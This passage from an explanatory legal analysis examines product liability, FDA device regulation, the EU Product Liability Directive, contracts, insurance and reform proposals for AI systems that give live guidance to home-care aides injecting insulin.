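Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug or device can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who knows the patient and decides what to do about the risk. A maker of live AI guidance might try the same defense, arguing that it warned the delegating nurse that the system misreads dose windows in poor light.

But the nurse may have read that warning months before the aide carries out the task. The aide hasn't been trained to weigh the risk and has no authority to change the plan. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, makes an exception for such cases. If the maker of a prescription product has reason to know that health professionals won't be in a position to reduce a risk, it must warn the patient directly. Courts reached a similar result for mass vaccination programs, where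 people received vaccines without a doctor assessing them individually.

During live guidance, a warning such as "I can't read the dose. Don't inject" is useful if the aide hears it at the right moment. The defense that the maker relied on a nurse to pass on its warnings is strongest if a nurse is watching every injection. It would be hard for a maker to use if it advertised the system as a way to manage without a nurse.

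The maker may have to warn the agency too. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a patient suffered complications after a surgeon's first unsupervised operation with a surgical robot. The Washington Supreme Court held that the maker had to warn the hospital that bought the robot, as well as the surgeon. A home-care agency likewise buys the system and decides which aides use it.

### When live guidance is a medical device

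The maker also has to consider the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Congress has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, but only if it meets four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is nonbinding, explains how the agency interprets them:

- The software doesn't analyze medical images, or signals from tests and sensors.
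- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
- It supports a health care professional's decision without directing it.
- The professional can review the reasons for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

Live guidance for insulin would probably fail most of these criteria. FDA counts an ordinary picture as a medical image if software analyzes it for a medical purpose, so video of a dose window could count. A single glucose result is medical information, but repeated readings from a glucose sensor are a pattern, and software that analyzes them is a device.

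Software that advises patients or caregivers is also a device. A maker would gain little by arguing that Washington's certified aides are health care professionals. They may fit FDA's definition, which covers anyone a state has licensed, registered or certified to administer health care, but the system tells the aide to stop instead of offering options. FDA also considers even a professional unlikely to have time to review the reasons for advice during a critical, time-sensitive task. For both reasons, the system would still fall under FDA's rules if a nurse were watching.

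FDA's examples of devices include software similar to such a system, which calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose. An app that only displays the nurse's written steps might avoid regulation, since FDA doesn't enforce its requirements for some low-risk software.

The nearest precedent for live guidance is Caption Guidance, the ultrasound program that eight nurses used in the 2021 trial. FDA authorized it on February 7, 2020, through De Novo, its process for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Acquisition and/or Optimization Guidance System* (2025) requires makers of such software to test it with representative users and patients, show that their training works, and specify in advance how they will assess later changes. The label must state that only qualified medical professionals may interpret the images.

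FDA identified two risks: the software may fail to give guidance, and the operator may fail to follow it. Either failure could cause delay, a longer examination or unnecessary procedures with ultrasound, but an overdose with insulin, so FDA might well demand stronger evidence for an insulin system. Later ultrasound products can take a shorter route by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an authorized one. A system for insulin pens probably couldn't claim equivalence to Caption Guidance, because that product's category covers only software that helps to obtain images or diagnostic signals.

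Authorization also depends on who uses the product. An FDA official cited registered nurses in a family clinic as an example of users of Caption Guidance (Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA clears AI to assist clinicians with cardiac ultrasound imaging*). Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, stresses that regulators clear such tools for specific views, patients and types of user. An agency that gave aides a system authorized only for nurses would go beyond what the FDA had reviewed.

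### What authorization does to a lawsuit

FDA authorization can block some claims against a maker, depending on the kind of review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over devices that went through premarket approval, FDA's most demanding review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a pacemaker that FDA let onto the market as substantially equivalent to an existing device.

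De Novo authorization falls somewhere in between. If FDA required a particular warning, a court might reject a claim that state law required a different one. A claim that the maker built the alarm badly would have a better chance. The maker could still show the jury that FDA had reviewed the system, which is evidence of a reasonable design but usually not conclusive.

If the maker never sought authorization, the patient can't sue for that alone, because enforcing the federal device law is the government's job. The patient would still have to prove that a defect or the maker's negligence caused the harm. Some courts would accept the violation as evidence of negligence.

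### When the agency uses a general-purpose assistant

An agency might have its aides use an ordinary AI assistant with live video instead of a specialist product, adding the nurse's plan as a prompt. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* explains that whether the assistant is a medical device depends largely on its intended use, which FDA judges partly from the maker's claims and marketing. A company that sells an assistant for cooking and homework doesn't become a device maker because one aide uses it to check an insulin injection, but it might if its advertisements showed a caregiver doing so. A vendor that marketed the assistant as an injection supervisor could itself be selling an unauthorized device.

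A maker must also guard against misuse that it can reasonably foresee. Terms that forbid medical use help the maker, but they help less if it knows that many people ask the assistant about insulin and that the assistant readily answers. A patient would have a stronger case if the assistant coached the aide through the whole injection without suggesting that the aide consult a nurse. Even then, a jury could put most of the blame on the agency, which chose a tool that wasn't sold for this purpose.

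A vendor that builds its product on another company's model is the maker of the product, and the model is a component. The model's developer is generally liable if the model itself was defective, or if the developer took a substantial part in designing the finished product and caused its defect. The AI LEAD Act would also extend liability to businesses that substantially alter or misuse an AI system they deploy, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

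### The four failures

The table applies the four ways guidance can fail to the maker.

| Failure | What the patient could try to prove | The maker's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed error: the aide dials 18 units instead of 8 and hears no warning | The system confirmed a dose it couldn't read, or the maker concealed its miss rate | The aide dialed the wrong dose, and the maker had disclosed the miss rate |
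| Wrong instruction: the system names the wrong pen | The software contradicted the nurse's plan, with no check to prevent this | The agency had entered the wrong pen |
| Lost connection: the guidance stops midway | The system froze without telling the aide, or stored no instructions on the phone | The agency ignored clear advice about coverage and backup |
| Ignored warning: the aide injects anyway | The alarm came too late or was unclear, or constant false alarms had taught aides to ignore it | The warning was clear, correct and in time |

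The patient's claim against the maker is strongest when the system gives a wrong instruction, because the product created the danger. When the system only misses an error, the maker can argue, as the agency can, that the patient would have received the same 18 units without it. That argument is weaker if the maker sold the system as a replacement for nurses' visits.

The maker would struggle to defend a system that keeps showing a frozen picture as if it were live after the connection drops, when a simple "guidance lost" message could have prevented the harm. It would be in a similar position if aides ignored its warnings and most alarms in its own tests were false, because the FDA already expects makers of ultrasound guidance to plan for operators who don't follow it. The patient would still have to show that the aide would probably have heeded a better alarm.

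The maker can blame a nurse who was watching, though usually this only reduces the maker's share of the damages. If the AI was supervising alone, the maker can blame only the aide and the agency. A maker that sold the AI to supervise alone would also struggle to explain why its instructions told the aide to check with a nurse.

### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly includes software and AI, so a patient there wouldn't have to argue that software is a product. The directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. It replaces a 1985 directive written when products were mostly physical and worked on their own, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

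A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, who it is intended for, and how it may change if it keeps learning. A system intended for aides therefore has to be safe when they use it.

The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Once a patient has presented a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs. The court presumes a defect in any of these cases:

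- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the harm.

The court can also presume the defect, its link to the harm, or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that what is to be presumed is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. If the dial clearly showed 18 and the system announced 8, the patient could point to an obvious malfunction. But if a thumb had covered the 1, the patient might need the presumption for complex cases.

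The maker's liability also covers updates, which can change the model long after the agency buys it. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. Under the new directive, it can't use this defense for a defect caused by software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. If an update in March makes the system misread one brand of pen, the maker is liable even if the January version read it correctly. An agency that substantially modifies the system outside the maker's control can become liable as a manufacturer.

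The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original text gave the date as December 9, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), but a correction made it a day earlier. December 9 is still the deadline for member states to transpose the directive, or write it into national law. In August 2026, the 27 states stood as follows.

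| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Had draft laws | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Had taken initial steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the furthest along of the states with drafts and expected to adopt their laws in the fall. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, according to *Transposition Time* by the law firm CMS. If a state misses the deadline, a patient generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

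National laws will still differ. A maker can usually defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Reed Smith reports that Germany is keeping this defense, while Finland will continue to exclude it. A maker whose model fails in a way that no known test could have revealed might escape liability in Germany but not in Finland.

### Disclaimers, contracts and insurance

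A disclaimer such as "for information only" rarely defeats the claim of a patient who never agreed to it. At most, it works as a warning to the aide or the agency. In the EU, makers can't use a contract to exclude or limit their liability under the directive to injured people.

Contracts matter more between the maker and the agency. The maker might cap what it owes the agency at one year's fees and require the agency to reimburse any damages the maker has to pay patients. Suppose the agency pays $24,000 a year and a court orders the maker to pay a patient $500,000. Under that contract, the agency would owe the maker the $500,000, even if the software caused the injury. If the agency had paid the patient instead, it could recover only $24,000 from the maker.

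Courts often enforce such terms between businesses, though many require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, argues that AI developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the model. A home-care agency is in a similar position. It should ask the maker to pay for injuries caused by defects in the system, give notice before changing the model, and preserve the logs. It should also ask for proof of insurance, because a promise to pay is worth little if the maker is a start-up with no money.

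Each policy may leave part of the risk uncovered. A nurse's or agency's professional liability policy covers mistakes in care, but the insurer might dispute whether an AI's instruction counts as professional care. Technology policies often exclude bodily injury, and some insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. Many policies also exclude liability that the customer took on only by contract, so the agency could have to pay the $500,000 itself. Reed Smith advises companies to check their exclusions and contractual promises before the new directive applies. A US agency would be wise to ask its insurer, before the first injection, to state in writing whether its policy covers AI guidance.

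### Proposals for closing the gaps

A patient who spent two nights in the hospital might have a good claim against the maker but not find it worth bringing. Experts in AI and medicine could cost more than the hospital bill, and the maker holds most of the evidence. Proposed reforms would change who has to prove what, or who pays.

Under strict liability, the patient would not have to prove negligence or, in the rule's broadest form, even a defect. The Future of Life Institute proposes strict liability for the most powerful AI systems, but only when they cause catastrophic harm, which would not include a single insulin overdose. A broader rule might discourage useful products. If a system stopped 12 of 20 dangerous errors, its maker would have to pay for every injury from the other 8 and raise its price to cover them, so some agencies might not buy it.

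The institute's model state bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) fits the insulin case better. It would classify the most capable AI models, called frontier models, as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else has substantially altered the model. It would also allow joint and several liability, which lets the patient collect the full damages from any company found liable. The patient could then still be paid if the guidance vendor had gone bankrupt. But a developer only slightly at fault could end up paying for an agency's understaffing, or the agency for a bad model.

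The Institute for Law & AI also recommends joint and several liability, and suggests limiting powerful developers' use of contracts to shift their liability to others. That would protect a small agency with little bargaining power, although the maker would probably charge more. The institute also wants developers to monitor and respond to harm after release. Monitoring live guidance could reveal that a new model misreads one brand of pen, but the maker might have to collect more video from patients' homes.

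A compensation fund could pay patients without a lawsuit. The United States has run one for vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a tax on each dose. In an invented example where one guided injection in 100,000 causes an injury costing $50,000, a levy of 50 cents per injection would cover the payments. That is about $180 a year for a patient who injects once a day. But low glucose is common among people who take insulin, even when nobody makes a mistake, so the fund would still have to decide which cases the guidance caused. A flat levy would charge careful and careless makers the same rate. The fund could charge more to makers whose systems cause more injuries, provided makers had to report those injuries.

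For a single overdose, the most useful change may be to follow the EU in requiring the maker to disclose evidence and presuming a defect if it refuses. US courts can already order a company to hand over evidence, but usually only after the patient sues, and often only after the lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss. A state could require the maker to give an injured patient the video, alarm log and model version soon after the injury. The patient could then find out whether the system misread the dial before paying for an expert. Makers would object that this exposes trade secrets, though a court could restrict who sees them.
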